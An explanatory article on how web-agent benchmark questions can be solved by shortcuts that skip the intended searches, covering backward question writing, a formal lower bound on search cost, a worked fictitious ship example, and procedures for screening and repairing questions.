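# Shortcuts in web-agent benchmarks: how questions get solved without the intended search, and how to screen for them

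## What a shortcut is in a web-agent benchmark

A web-agent benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that an AI agent must solve by searching the web or operating websites. An agent is a language model that can search, open pages, click, type, and choose its next step based on what it finds. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and other people rely on them to decide whether to use an agent for real research.

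A web-agent benchmark score is informative only if the agent had to search or operate the site to succeed, and often it didn't have to. A question that seems to need ten searches may have its answer on one page, or may contain a detail that gives the answer away. A question's intended route is the sequence of searches and inferences that its writer meant the solver to need. A shortcut is any way to the answer that skips a substantial part of that route.

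### Two kinds of benchmark

*VeriWeb* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of its own, sorts existing web benchmarks into two broad groups, information-seeking and interaction-centric.

In an information-seeking benchmark, the agent receives a question, may look anywhere on the web, and returns a short answer. A grading program, often a second language model, compares that answer with the gold answer, which the question's author supplied. One prominent benchmark is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 English questions that Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2025. Frontier models now answer about nine in ten of them correctly. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

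An interaction-centric benchmark gives the agent an instruction and a website on which to carry it out. *WebRetriever* (2026) includes tasks such as listing the Hindi action films now showing in Ahmedabad, or finding the most downloaded dataset of a certain type and rating on the data-sharing site Kaggle. According to *SGR-Bench* (2026), such benchmarks mainly test execution in the browser, which means acting on the right element of the page and completing a workflow of several steps. Some of these benchmarks run on copies of websites that the researchers host themselves. Others run on the live web, such as the one in *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which has 300 tasks on 136 sites.

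The two groups overlap. The answer to the Ahmedabad task is a list of titles, and a search engine might supply that list without the agent visiting the cinema site. To measure how often this works, Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that searches Google, opens a link from the results and looks for the answer there. It solved about half of the 100 tasks they sampled from WebVoyager, an older and widely used benchmark of website navigation.

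### Writing a question backwards from its answer

A hard search question needs an answer that is difficult to find and easy to grade. Question writers usually get both by working backwards from the answer. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for a Chinese-language counterpart to BrowseComp. Each annotator first picked a fact, such as a person's name, a date or a title, that reliable sources confirm and that isn't common knowledge. The annotator then added conditions of time, place, category or description until only that fact satisfied them all.

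One of their questions starts from the title of a television drama, *Love of Parents*. The solver sees only three clues, not the title: the actress in the second female role entered show business in 1993, the lead actress's current husband comes from Huzhou in Zhejiang province, and the leading man performed on the national Spring Festival Gala six years later. Finding the drama should take a while, because many actresses started work in 1993 and search engines can't filter actresses by their husbands' hometowns. Checking a proposed title takes a few minutes with the cast list.

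The weakness of this procedure is that it only requires the author, who starts from the answer, to confirm that all the clues together leave a single answer. A solver starts from the clues and can stop as soon as *any* group of them leaves a single answer. Such a group, called an identifying subset, may be much smaller than the full set of clues. Six clues can form 63 different groups, and the procedure requires the author to check only the group containing all six.

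*FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also gives a formal account of how much effort the easiest route to an answer takes, includes an example of a shortcut. One question asks for a year in the middle of the twentieth century and gives four separate clues, including an international convention on displaced persons and a grappling match in a country on the Paraná River. The agent first searched for only one clue, the first regular colour broadcast by an American network in the last week of June. The results pointed to June 1951, which gave the agent the correct year. It then checked the other clues against the year it had already found.

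Adding clues does not remove a shortcut if two of the existing clues already single out the answer. When a draft question turned out to be too easy to search, Zhou and colleagues' annotators revised it or added constraints. An added constraint may hinder a solver who pastes the whole question into a search box, but a solver can also ignore it and search with the original clues. To remove the shortcut, the question writer has to delete the revealing clue or make it vaguer.

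Authors also tend to misjudge how agents search. On the scientific questions in *SciExplore* (2026), the number of retrieval steps a question required did not correlate with how hard agents found it. The paper's explanation is that human experts narrow a search with filters and named entities, whereas agents often guess a candidate and then verify it. Backward writing helps agents that guess, because it produces answers that are easy to check. This makes grading easy, but it also lets an agent with a few plausible dramas in mind quickly check each one.

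Some authors build questions forwards instead. For LakeQA, a benchmark over some 40 million files from Wikipedia and US government data, annotators began with one document and wrote a small question about it (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *LAKEQA*). They then looked for a second document and a question that needed the first answer, and kept extending the chain in this way. Reviewers confirmed that each answer was a prerequisite for the next question. The annotators still had to rewrite the finished question, because names in it could lead straight to the files. For instance, the word "vadir" is part of a file's name, so they referred instead to violent incidents in New York City public schools. Building a chain this way guarantees that one route to the answer has many dependent steps, but there may still be another route with fewer.

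The problem can get worse when a model writes the questions. In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) audited their reproductions of Dr. Zero, a system in which one model writes questions from a seed passage and another learns to answer them. The question-writing model was supposed to search for further passages and combine them. For more than 80% of the questions labelled "multi-hop", meaning they should need facts from several passages, it had not searched at all, and for most questions the answer was already in the seed passage. These were training questions, but machine-generated benchmark questions carry the same risk, because the label may record only what kind of question the model was told to write.

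### Three traps, and a fourth

Students at Peking University wrote the QuestBench benchmark as part of a course, with a checklist of three shortcut traps to test for before submitting a question. An appendix to *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) includes the checklist and describes the review rounds that followed. The example questions below are fictitious.

The first trap is a pre-existing solution, a page that already contains the information the solver was meant to gather. Suppose a question asks which of the lighthouses built by the engineer Tobias Renn was the last to lose its keeper. The author expects the solver to list Renn's lighthouses and then look up when each was automated. But a local history society has a page on Renn with a table of those dates, and one search finds it. To catch such pages, the QuestBench author searches combinations of the question's terms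 in several search engines and makes sure that no result gives the answer by the same reasoning. If one does, the author rewrites the question so that the solver must combine different information.

A trivial identifier is a single clue that determines the answer without any reasoning. Examples in the checklist are ISBNs, DOIs (the permanent codes of journal articles), atomic numbers, and a specific date paired with a name. For example, a question might ask for a chemist who grew up in a mining town, once played chess for her country, and wrote the article with a certain DOI. Anyone who looks up the DOI will find the chemist's name under the article's title, without needing the clues about the mining town or chess. The remedy is to replace the code with several properties that many articles share, such as the decade, the subject and the number of co-authors, which narrow the possibilities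 only in combination. Checking only for codes and dates will miss some cases, such as the colour broadcast in the 1951 question, an ordinary description that gave the answer away much as a DOI would have.

In a bypassable multi-step design, the question appears to require steps that the solver can skip. For example, a question might say that a Slovenian novelist dedicated her first book to her piano teacher, who founded a summer music festival, and ask in which year the festival moved into a disused sawmill. The intended route runs from the novel to its dedication, then to the teacher, the festival and the year. But a search for a Slovenian music festival in a former sawmill leads directly to the festival's own history page, and the solver never learns who the novelist or the teacher was. In the checklist's test for this shortcut, the question's author combines clues from the start and end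 of the chain to see whether they yield the answer on their own. If they do, the steps need to be linked more tightly, so that the last search depends on something found only in the middle of the chain.

These traps all come from the wording of the question and from what is on the web, but a model may also know the answer already. Deng and colleagues gave an agent a question that asked for a legendary queen. It described a coastal town linked to a Roman conqueror, who crossed a boundary river and set off wars that ended in a naval battle and the queen's death. The agent proposed Cleopatra before its first search and included her name in a later query.

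Models often answer from memory even on questions that look much harder. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports closed-book tests, in which models have no search tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. QuestBench's checklist omits this shortcut, although its first round of screening drops questions that a baseline model answers directly with high confidence. Memory is also the only shortcut that tends to work on more questions over time even if the questions and the web stay the same, because later models are trained on later text and can recall more facts.

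### What shortcuts do to a score

An agent that spots the most revealing clue and searches for it first is doing what a good librarian would do, so it seems fair to give it full credit for a right answer and blame the question for the shortcut. The shortcut does harm when people draw conclusions from the score.

Shortcuts can lower a benchmark's construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. When construct validity is low, they note, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. If people read a benchmark as a measure of long, many-step research, but a fifth of its questions can be solved with one query, then part of the score measures one-query search, perhaps well, instead of long research.

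*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) states that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. A shortcut violates the "only if" condition because it lets an agent solve the task without that ability. An impossible task violates the "if" condition. A grading program that accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones is a separate problem, which rewriting the question will not fix.

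The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Let *s* be the share of questions that have a shortcut, *c* the rate at which an agent solves those questions, and *a* the rate at which it solves the rest. The benchmark is supposed to report *a*. What it reports is

score = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

Suppose that 20% of the questions have shortcuts and that agents solve these 95% of the time. The shortcut questions then add 0.20 × 95 = 19 points to each agent's score. An agent that solves 40% of the remaining questions gets another 0.80 × 40 = 32 points and scores 51%. An agent that solves 30% of them gets 24 points and scores 43%. The shortcuts raise both scores and shrink the gap between the agents from 10 points to 8. The weaker agent gains more, 13 points against 11, because it would have failed more of these questions without the shortcuts.

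| Share of questions with shortcuts | Agent that solves 40% of the rest | Agent that solves 30% of the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 10% | 45.5% | 36.5% | 9 points |
| 20% | 51% | 43% | 8 points |
| 40% | 62% | 56% | 6 points |

A smaller gap between two agents' scores is harder to distinguish from chance. Assuming the agents' results are independent samples, distinguishing 51% from 43% takes roughly 70% more questions than distinguishing 40% from 30% with the same confidence.

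The example also favors the benchmark by assuming that both agents take the shortcuts equally often. If the stronger agent tends to follow the intended route and sometimes gets lost, it might solve only half of the shortcut questions. Its score would then be 10 + 32 = 42%, one point below the weaker agent's, and the benchmark would rank the two in the wrong order.

Knowing *s* and *c*, one could solve the equation for *a* and correct the score, but neither can be worked out from the score alone. A score of 51% could come from an agent that solves 51% of the questions on a benchmark with no shortcuts. With the same 95% success on shortcuts, it could also come from an agent that solves 40% of the remaining questions when a fifth have shortcuts, or about 22% when two fifths do.

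## Working out the cheapest route to the answer

Since the score can't reveal shortcuts, a benchmark's builder has to work out, for each question, the fewest searches that could be enough to answer it, whatever route its writer had in mind. Deng and colleagues define this number exactly and prove a lower bound on it. They developed the theory to write training questions for search agents, but it applies equally to benchmark questions.

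### Candidates, clues and searches

The theory starts with a pool of candidates, which contains everything that could be the answer. If a question asks for a ship, the candidates are ships. Each clue is a condition that a candidate either meets or fails to meet. Any group of clues then has an answer set, made up of the candidates that meet every condition in the group. With *X* for the pool and *P* for a group of clues,

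Ans(*P*) = { *x* in *X* : *x* meets every clue in *P* }

A subset of clues *P* is an identifying subset if Ans(*P*) = {*y*}, where *y* is the gold answer. Adding a clue can remove candidates from the answer set but can't add any, so every larger subset that contains an identifying subset also identifies the answer.

A solver can run a query only if it already has the names and values in it, either from the question or from a page it has retrieved. Deng and colleagues give the example of searching for an academic advisor's other students. The solver can run that search immediately if the question names the advisor, but otherwise it has to find the name first.

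A valid route is a sequence of searches that the solver could issue in that order and whose results together confirm every clue in some identifying subset. *Q*(*P*) is the fewest searches in any valid route that confirms the subset *P*, and *Q* is the lowest *Q*(*P*) over all identifying subsets.

This comparison treats the intended route like any other, but some other measures of difficulty are based only on that route. *MMSearch-OPD* (2026), which builds harder questions for agents that search with images and text, adds up the new pieces of evidence that each step of the designed chain requires. The paper notes that this sum doesn't give the shortest possible route. The calculation also assumes that every added piece of evidence is necessary, which is false for a question with a shortcut.

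### The lower bound

Finding the cheapest route directly would mean comparing every possible sequence of searches, so Deng and colleagues bound its cost with two simpler numbers. *M*(*P*) is the smallest number of searches that would retrieve enough evidence to confirm every clue in *P*, if the solver could type any query from the start. To get dep(*P*), take the longest chain of dependent searches in each valid route for *P*, and keep the smallest of these lengths. The bound is

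*Q* ≥ min over identifying subsets *P* of max{ *M*(*P*), dep(*P*) }

So one takes the larger of the two numbers for each identifying subset, and then the smallest of those results. No route to the answer can take less effort than that.

Any route that confirms *P* must retrieve enough evidence to do so, and *M*(*P*) is the fewest searches that can. Having to find names first may add searches but can't save any. The route also contains a chain of dependent searches, which takes at least dep(*P*) searches, so the total is at least the larger of *M*(*P*) and dep(*P*). Adding the two would overstate the number of searches needed, because one search can both confirm a clue and supply the name for the next query. The formula takes the minimum over subsets because a solver can choose whichever identifying subset takes the fewest searches to confirm.

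Which number matters more depends on the question. *SearchAtlas* (2026), an analysis of agents' search strategies, distinguishes questions with parallel constraints, which a solver can usually check independently, from questions with sequential constraints, which a solver does best to work through one at a time. A parallel question has short chains, so its bound can be high only if its clues require many separate searches. A sequential question can have a high bound because its chain is long, even if confirming the answer takes few pages.

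The bound has a corollary that is probably more useful to a question writer than the bound itself. If one query, issued from the start, retrieves evidence that confirms an identifying subset, then *Q* = 1. That query is a valid route on its own, so *Q* is at most 1, and confirming anything takes at least one search. This holds regardless of the question's length, so even a question with forty clues and a ten-step intended route has *Q* = 1 if such a query exists.

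### A ship with four names

Suppose that a question, invented for this purpose, asks for a ship and gives four clues:

1. The ship was launched at a yard in Dundee for a tea merchant.
2. Under its second name, it carried a circus across the Baltic.
3. Under its third name, it laid telegraph cable between two islands.
4. Under its last name, it was a floating school in a Norwegian port.

The yard built two other ships for the same merchant. The *sister ship* fits clues 1, 2 and 3 but was scrapped. The *rival ship* fits clues 1, 3 and 4 but never carried a circus. Any group of clues without clue 4 therefore fits the sister ship as well as the gold answer, and any group without clue 2 also fits the rival. Only the gold answer fits both clues 2 and 4, so the identifying subsets are the four of the 15 possible groups that contain both.

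Assume at first that the only source is a maritime archive, which keeps a separate file for each name a ship has had. A solver can search it only by a ship's name or by shipyard and first owner. Each file lists the ship's earlier names and its next one. The solver starts with the yard and the merchant, finds the second name, then uses each name to find the next until reaching the last file. This takes four searches, and each after the first depends on the one before. Clues 2 and 4 identify the ship, and only two files are needed to confirm them, but the file for clue 4 is at the end of the chain. The bound is therefore 4 searches, the same number the intended route takes.

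Now suppose the web also has two lists. A circus historian's page lists six ships that carried circuses across the Baltic, and a Norwegian museum's page lists the country's floating schools, with each ship's former names. A solver can find both pages using only words from the question, and only one ship is on both. The table shows how these lists affect each identifying subset.

| Clues | Archive only: *M* | Archive only: dep | Archive only: larger | With lists: *M* | With lists: dep | With lists: larger |
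|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The bound is the smallest entry in a "larger" column, so it falls from 4 to 2, and two searches are enough. Confirming all four clues would still take four searches, but the solver doesn't need to confirm them all. The same question, with the same wording, can need four searches when it is written and two a year later because a historian has published a list.

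Finally, suppose the writer makes clue 4 more vivid by adding that the pupils called the ship "the school that slept on the tide". No other ship had that nickname, so clue 4 now identifies the answer by itself. A search for the phrase brings up the museum's page about the ship, and the cost is 1.

In each version of this example, the bound equals the number of searches the solver actually needs, but it can also be too low. Without lists, the solver might need the name of the circus before it can confirm clue 2 and the name of a headmaster before it can confirm clue 4. If each name takes a separate search, the pair takes four searches. But only two of those searches confirm a clue, and neither chain is longer than two, so the bound for the pair is 2. The bound can therefore prove that every valid route is long, but not that a short one exists.

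### Four risks

Deng and colleagues use the model to classify shortcuts by what makes the route cheaper.

Single-clue selectivity means that one clue, or a small group of clues, leaves only the gold answer or a few candidates. It can add small groups to the identifying subsets, so the minimum is taken over more subsets. The colour broadcast in the question about 1951 is their example. A small identifying subset is a shortcut only if the evidence for it is easy to reach, as the archive version of the ship question shows. A clue that leaves five candidates lets a solver concentrate on those five, even though it doesn't identify the answer.

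Co-coverage lowers *M*(*P*) because one retrieved page confirms several clues at once. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a Pacific holding company that grew out of ventures a hotelier started in Apia, Samoa, in the early 1900s. The agent's first query combined most of these clues. A single search snippet named Grey Investment Group and described it as a Samoan investment enterprise with tourism and hospitality interests and assets across the Pacific.

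An exposed constant is a name, number or distinctive phrase in the question that a solver would otherwise have to find. It can lower dep(*P*), because the solver can start with searches that would otherwise come late in a chain. One of their questions asks for a Canadian forestry union leader. It refers to his city indirectly, through the Indigenous word for "grizzly bear", and adds details about a lake and a pickleball player with the same name. But it also quotes his remark that people in the province "want to work, not protest". The agent put those words into a query in its second round, and the results named Jack Munro.

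The remaining risk is prior knowledge, as with Cleopatra. It does not change *M*, dep or *Q*, because all three describe what a solver must retrieve if it relies only on evidence.

The risks overlap. For example, the ship's nickname is both an exposed constant, because a solver can paste it into a search box, and a clue that fits only one ship. The risks therefore correspond only approximately to the three traps in *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction*.

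| Risk | What it changes in the model | Nearest trap in the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Co-coverage | Lowers *M*(*P*) | Pre-existing solution |
| Single-clue selectivity | Adds small identifying subsets | Trivial identifier |
| Exposed constants | Can lower dep(*P*) | Bypassable multi-step design, and trivial identifier when the constant is a code such as a DOI |
| Prior knowledge | Nothing, because it acts through the solver | None |

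The model's categories are broader than the traps. For instance, co-coverage includes a page that confirms only two of six clues, and that page is enough to answer the question if those two clues identify the answer.

The difference matters most for bypassed steps. On the ship question, the checklist's test would combine the first and last clues. Both fit the rival ship as well as the gold answer, so the question could easily pass. The test would miss the easier route through clues 2 and 4. A writer who followed the model would also try that pair and any other group of clues that a solver could search for directly.

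### Where the model stops

The numbers in the ship example are exact only because the ships are invented. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can feasibly compute these quantities on the open web. Showing that clues 2 and 4 fit only one ship would require a complete record of ships that carried circuses, and computing *M* and dep would require comparing every possible route.

Answer sets are easier to compute in a closed database. Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026), in *Wikidata Search Traces*, build questions from a frozen copy of Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers maintain. The copy holds about 48 million entities, and a program can count how many meet a condition, such as the 2,331 that took part in the 24 Hours of Le Mans. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, also build questions from Wikidata. They discard a question if some of the entities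 it names narrow the answer down as far as all of them do.

These checks are only as good as the database. Chenene and colleagues limit their guarantee to the frozen copy, and their illustrative example shows why this limit matters. It describes the 1986 Monaco Grand Prix as a race in that year's Formula One season, held at a street circuit. Detroit and Adelaide also hosted races on street circuits that season, so three races fit the description. Even a correct answer set doesn't establish how much searching a question requires, because *M* and dep depend on what a particular search tool returns.

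The proof is also limited to an idealised solver that has no prior knowledge of the question's subject and answers only after its evidence has confirmed an identifying subset. Deng and colleagues show that the best such solver needs at least *Q* searches on average, counting only successful attempts.

That last condition leaves out a lot of work. In the archive version of the ship question, the first search returns three ships, and nothing in the results shows which one to follow. A solver that picks one at random, and gives up if it is wrong, succeeds a third of the time and uses four searches when it does. A solver that keeps trying until it finds the right ship needs six on average. Trying the sister ship before the right one wastes three searches, because the sister ship fails only on clue 4. Trying the rival before the right one wastes one. Each mistake has an even chance of happening,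 so together they add an average of two searches to the four.

With a larger pool, this extra work can far exceed the bound. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) gives the expected number of tries to find one target among *N* items in no useful order as (*N* + 1)/2. If the merchant had ordered 99 ships, a solver would need 50 tries on average to find the right one, and the bound would still be 4.

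Real agents can also do better than the bound by remembering or guessing. A model that already knows about the floating school needs no searches. An agent that has found only the list of circus ships can name one of the six and be right a sixth of the time, after a single search. The question about the Samoan company may be a milder case. Deng and colleagues' summary of the snippet includes neither the founder nor the early 1900s, so their idealised solver might have had to keep searching, whereas a real agent can answer without searching further.

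Finally, there may be a shortcut that no agent finds. *Q* takes into account every query that the search tool accepts, including ones that nobody would think to type. If no current agent searches for ships that carried circuses, the shortcut in the ship question has no effect on today's scores, though a later agent may well use it. Finding a shortcut shows that the question has one, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it has none. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark of visual search, applies a similar rule when it tests clues by removing them one at a time. A clue is redundant if a solver that answered the original question also answers the one without the clue, but a failure alone doesn't count as evidence that the clue was necessary.

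## Checking whether one page already gives the answer

Nobody can compute the easiest route to an answer on the open web, but an author can check for the worst case, where one search answers the question. A direct answer page is one that an easy search finds and that gives the answer without the intended reasoning. Looking for one takes only a few search engines and some patience, so it makes sense to do it before anyone else works on the draft.

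### Kinds of page to look for

The most obvious kind is an article that contains all the question's clues. Backward writing makes these likely, because an author who starts from a fact often has a page about it open and takes several clues from it. One of Zhou and colleagues' questions asks for a form of Chinese painting that originated in the Yuan dynasty and became popular in the late Qing. The other clues are that a famous painter, according to legend, invented it after drinking, and that a province put it on its heritage list between 2010 and 2015. An encyclopedia entry on the art form could easily contain all of this, but it is a direct answer page only if a solver can find it without knowing the art form's name.

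A list or table, like the history society's table of Renn's lighthouses, may already combine the facts that the solver was supposed to combine. Lists are easy to overlook in search results because the snippet under a link shows only a line or two, and the important row may be far down the page.

A database record for a film, for example, has separate fields for the director, cast, running time and production company, and each field can match a clue. General search engines may index such records poorly, even though the database's own search form lets anyone filter by those fields. If the clues look like database fields, the question's author should also search the database. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of questions grounded in Korean contexts, has an error category for agents that can't reach evidence behind difficult page structures. A more capable agent may therefore be able to reach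 a record that another agent can't.

Forum threads are a risk because people describe films, books and ships they half remember, and strangers reply with the names. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in 13 languages, excludes questions that depend on isolated posts by individual social-media users, because such posts are fragile and may raise privacy concerns. But that rule covers only the evidence for the answer, so a thread can still give away the answer to a question whose official evidence is a book.

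Finally, a search engine may generate a summary above the results. The *GISA* benchmark (2026) instructed its annotators, who found the reference answers by hand, to ignore Google's summaries. But an author looking for shortcuts should read them, because an agent with an ordinary browser can read them too. A summary may combine several pages, so it can give the answer even if no single page does. The risk depends on the agent's search tool. The one in *LiveBrowseComp* returned up to ten links with text snippets.

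Pages that copy the benchmark itself are a separate problem, which mostly arises after publication.

### Several clues on one page

Many direct answer pages give the answer through co-coverage, meaning that one page covers several of the clues together. The question about the Samoan holding company shows how easily a question writer can overlook this, because its clues look like separate things to find out. A solver who treated them as a chain would identify the founder, trace the ventures in Apia and then find the company.

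The agent skipped all of that. Deng and colleagues report that its first query was "Apia Samoa early 1900s holding company founded by hospitality entrepreneur", which is roughly the question reduced to keywords. A single snippet then gave it the company's name. The agent hadn't named the company before this, so there is no sign that it recalled the name from memory. The problem is that the question describes the company's region, business and origins, which a short company profile naturally covers.

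Question writers can often tell that one page covers several clues by checking their own evidence before they search. An example question in *LiveBrowseComp* asks for a film about diaspora and the search for home, made by two production companies, with the same artist as director and lead actor. One page in the annotator's evidence list supports the second company, the theme and the artist's double role.

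Deng and colleagues measure how spread out the evidence is by dividing the number of distinct sources by the number of clues. If two pages support six clues, the result is 33%. They had a language model calculate this from agents' trajectories, but a question author can calculate it from a list of sources. A low figure is a good reason to search harder for a direct answer page, but a high figure doesn't rule one out, because an author may take six clues from six pages without knowing that a seventh page summarises them all.

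### Running the search

The author first writes down the gold answer and its aliases, since a results page may use a different spelling or an older name. Next come the queries, which should contain only what a solver could take from the question. For the question about which of Tobias Renn's lighthouses was the last to lose its keeper, a reasonable set would be:

1. the whole question, pasted in unchanged;
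2. its content words alone, such as "Tobias Renn lighthouse last keeper";
3. a few clues at a time, such as "Renn lighthouse automation date";
4. a description of the page that would spoil the question, such as "list of lighthouses by Tobias Renn";
5. the same idea in other words, such as "unmanned" or "automated" for "lost its keeper", and in the local language if the lighthouses are abroad.

Unlike the solver, the question's author knows the answer and can search for its name together with each clue, which quickly brings up the pages that cover several clues. The author can then try to reach those pages using only words from the question. If a plausible query finds one, the question has a direct answer page.

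The most important search engine to try is the one the benchmark's agents will use. *LiveBrowseComp* used a single search service for all its evaluations and lists this as a limitation, because another index might return different results. Other people will run a published benchmark with other tools, so trying at least two or three engines is worthwhile. Aji and colleagues, for example, tested models with their providers' built-in search, with the separate search service Exa, and with a multi-agent system that has its own browsing tools.

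The author should open any result that looks like a list, a profile or a record, since the snippet may leave out the part that gives the answer. Sources differ on what counts as a hit. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, an author revises a draft if the correct answer appears on the first page of results. This works for an unusual name, but a year or a country may appear there by chance. The checklist in *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* includes a check for a page that provides the answer by the same reasoning path. Read strictly, this would let the Samoan question through, because the snippet gave the company's name without any of the reasoning. It is better to count a result as a hit if a solver who saw it would have good reason to propose the answer. The author should also note pages that match several clues without naming the answer, because they may become hits when combined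 with another page.

A useful log records the exact query, the engine, the date, how many results the author read, and any hits or near hits. It also includes the queries that found nothing, since otherwise nobody can tell a thorough search from a brief one. *GISA* automated most of this with a background tool that saved annotators' queries, the content of the results pages, clicks and timestamps, and exported the record as a file.

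### The rules that benchmarks use

Published rules differ in how many queries they require and how far down the results the question writer must read. According to Wang and colleagues, annotators for BrowseComp tried up to five simple search-engine queries to confirm that none directly revealed the answer. Lee (2025) writes in *BrowseComp*, a set of reading notes on the benchmark, that the answer must not be accessible in the first few pages of Google results.

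After a question's author has done their own search, QuestBench has two reviewers independently try at least three search wordings each. It removes questions that fail the reviewers' test. If the reviewers disagree, the author revises the question using their comments, and QuestBench drops it if the reviewers still disagree.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions that bring up poor search results, instead has annotators label the results they expect for each question as either conflicting (correct and misleading answers mixed together) or unhelpful (no correct answers).

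| Benchmark | Queries | Engines | Results pages to read | Reason to reject or revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Up to five simple searches | Google | First few | A search reveals the answer |
| QuestBench | Combinations of terms by the author, then three or more wordings by each reviewer | Several, for the author | Not stated | A page or a straightforward search gives the answer |
| LiveBrowseComp | The question's text and trivial rewordings | Not stated | First three | The results contain the answer |
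| BrowseComp-ZH | Three keyword combinations on each engine | Baidu, Bing and Google | First | The answer appears on any engine |
| SealQA | The question itself | One such as Google | Not stated | The results are neither conflicting nor unhelpful |

At ten results per page, the BrowseComp-ZH rule requires scanning 90 results from nine searches, while the LiveBrowseComp rule requires scanning 30 for the question's text and another 30 for each rewording. For the same effort, running more queries is probably better than reading more pages of results. An agent that receives ten results per query won't see the third page of results, but it can easily issue another query that moves a web page listed there to the top. The LiveBrowseComp rule could also miss a web page that only a shorter or more selective query finds, because a long question contains many words that the page doesn't.

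A correct answer in the search results isn't always a shortcut. In tests with search on the larger set of SealQA questions, OpenAI's o3 model answered 34.7% correctly when the results were conflicting, with the right answer among wrong ones, and 30.0% when they were unhelpful. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. These gaps are small partly because SealQA refined each question until several models failed repeatedly. That process would have changed or removed many questions on which models could easily pick out the right answer.

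### How often the search misses a page

Suppose that a direct answer page exists and that any one reasonable query finds it with probability *p*. If the queries are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss it is

miss rate = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each query has a probability *p* of 0.2 of finding the page, three queries will all miss it 51% of the time and five will all miss it 33% of the time. It takes 14 queries to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

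| Chance that one query finds the page | Missed by 3 queries | Missed by 5 | Missed by 9 | Missed by 14 | Queries needed for under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 39% | 23% | 29 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 13% | 4% | 14 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 5 |

Nobody knows *p* for a real question, and 0.2 is only an illustration, but the numbers suggest that a handful of queries reliably catches only pages that are very easy to find.

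On QuestBench, GPT-5.5 averaged about 41 tool calls per question, including page visits. If 20 of those were independent searches, each with a 20% chance of finding the page that gives the answer, the agent would find it about 99% of the time. An author who runs far fewer searches can therefore miss a page that nearly every agent would find.

The real miss rate is probably higher than the formula gives, because one person's queries aren't independent. An author who calls a ship a "floating school" may use that phrase in every query and miss a page that uses "training vessel" instead. If the search engine hasn't indexed the page, every query on that engine fails. The author also knows the intended route, which makes it harder to think of searches a stranger would try.

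Suppose instead that half of all direct answer pages use wording that the author would think of, and each query finds such a page with probability 0.4. The author's queries never find the other half. The average chance per query is still 0.2, but five queries now miss the page 0.5 × 0.6⁵ + 0.5 = 54% of the time, compared with 33% when the queries were independent. More queries from the same author cannot bring this below 50%. A second person, another engine or a different language may help more than ten further attempts. Deliberately varied queries can miss less often than independent ones, if each finds pages that the others would miss.

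The share of accepted questions that still have a direct answer page depends on both the search's miss rate and how many drafts had such a page to begin with. If 40 of 100 drafts have one and the search misses a third of them, about 13 pass along with the 60 drafts without one, so about 18% of accepted questions have a direct answer page. If only 20 drafts have one, the same miss rate gives a share of about 8%.

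Zhou and colleagues had 480 preliminary questions that had passed the nine-search rule and a trial with two web-enabled models. Other annotators then tried to answer them using only search engines and found the answers to 76 of them, or 16%, within ten minutes. This shows that many easy questions passed a fairly demanding rule, but the 16% isn't an estimate of the miss rate. Some of the 76 may have taken two or three quick searches instead of one, or the annotator may have happened to know the subject. The other 404 may include questions with a direct answer page that nobody found in the time.

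### Repairing the question

When a search finds a page that gives the answer directly, the question writer has to change the evidence the question relies on, because the page will still be available if they only add a clue.

One fix is to take the clues from different sources. Deng and colleagues' question-generating system collects facts from Wikidata, ordinary web pages, structured databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps, and avoids selecting more than one fact from the same piece of evidence. For the question's central entity, it spreads the facts across sources where possible. For other entities, it uses only a sample of the sources to save effort, since it usually needs just one or two facts about each.

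Sources in different media are even less likely to overlap. One of Aji and colleagues' questions, written in German, begins with a video in which a YouTuber compares a street in a driving game with the real one. The solver has to find the street on a map, identify a nearby bank, and look up the profits of the bank's divisions in its 2010 remuneration report. A single web page is very unlikely to cover the video, the street and the report. On more ordinary subjects, an encyclopedia article may draw on all the sources the question's author used, so the revised question needs a new search for a page that answers it.

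Another repair is to use derived facts, which an author works out from two or more records or from the text of a source. Deng and colleagues use four methods:

- matching an attribute in separate records, for instance that two artists held concerts at the same venue;
- counting, for instance that a film's cast includes at least two winners of a certain award;
- comparing numbers, for instance that a scientist's advisor was a certain number of years older;
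- examining a text, for instance that a word appears at least three times in a song.

The first three usually work because nobody had a reason to publish the combination. But a venue's own list of past concerts may include both artists, so the author should search for the derived fact as well as for its parts. A fact from a song's lyrics works differently. A solver can confirm it from a single page but can't use it to find the song, because an ordinary search engine can't look up songs by how often they repeat a word.

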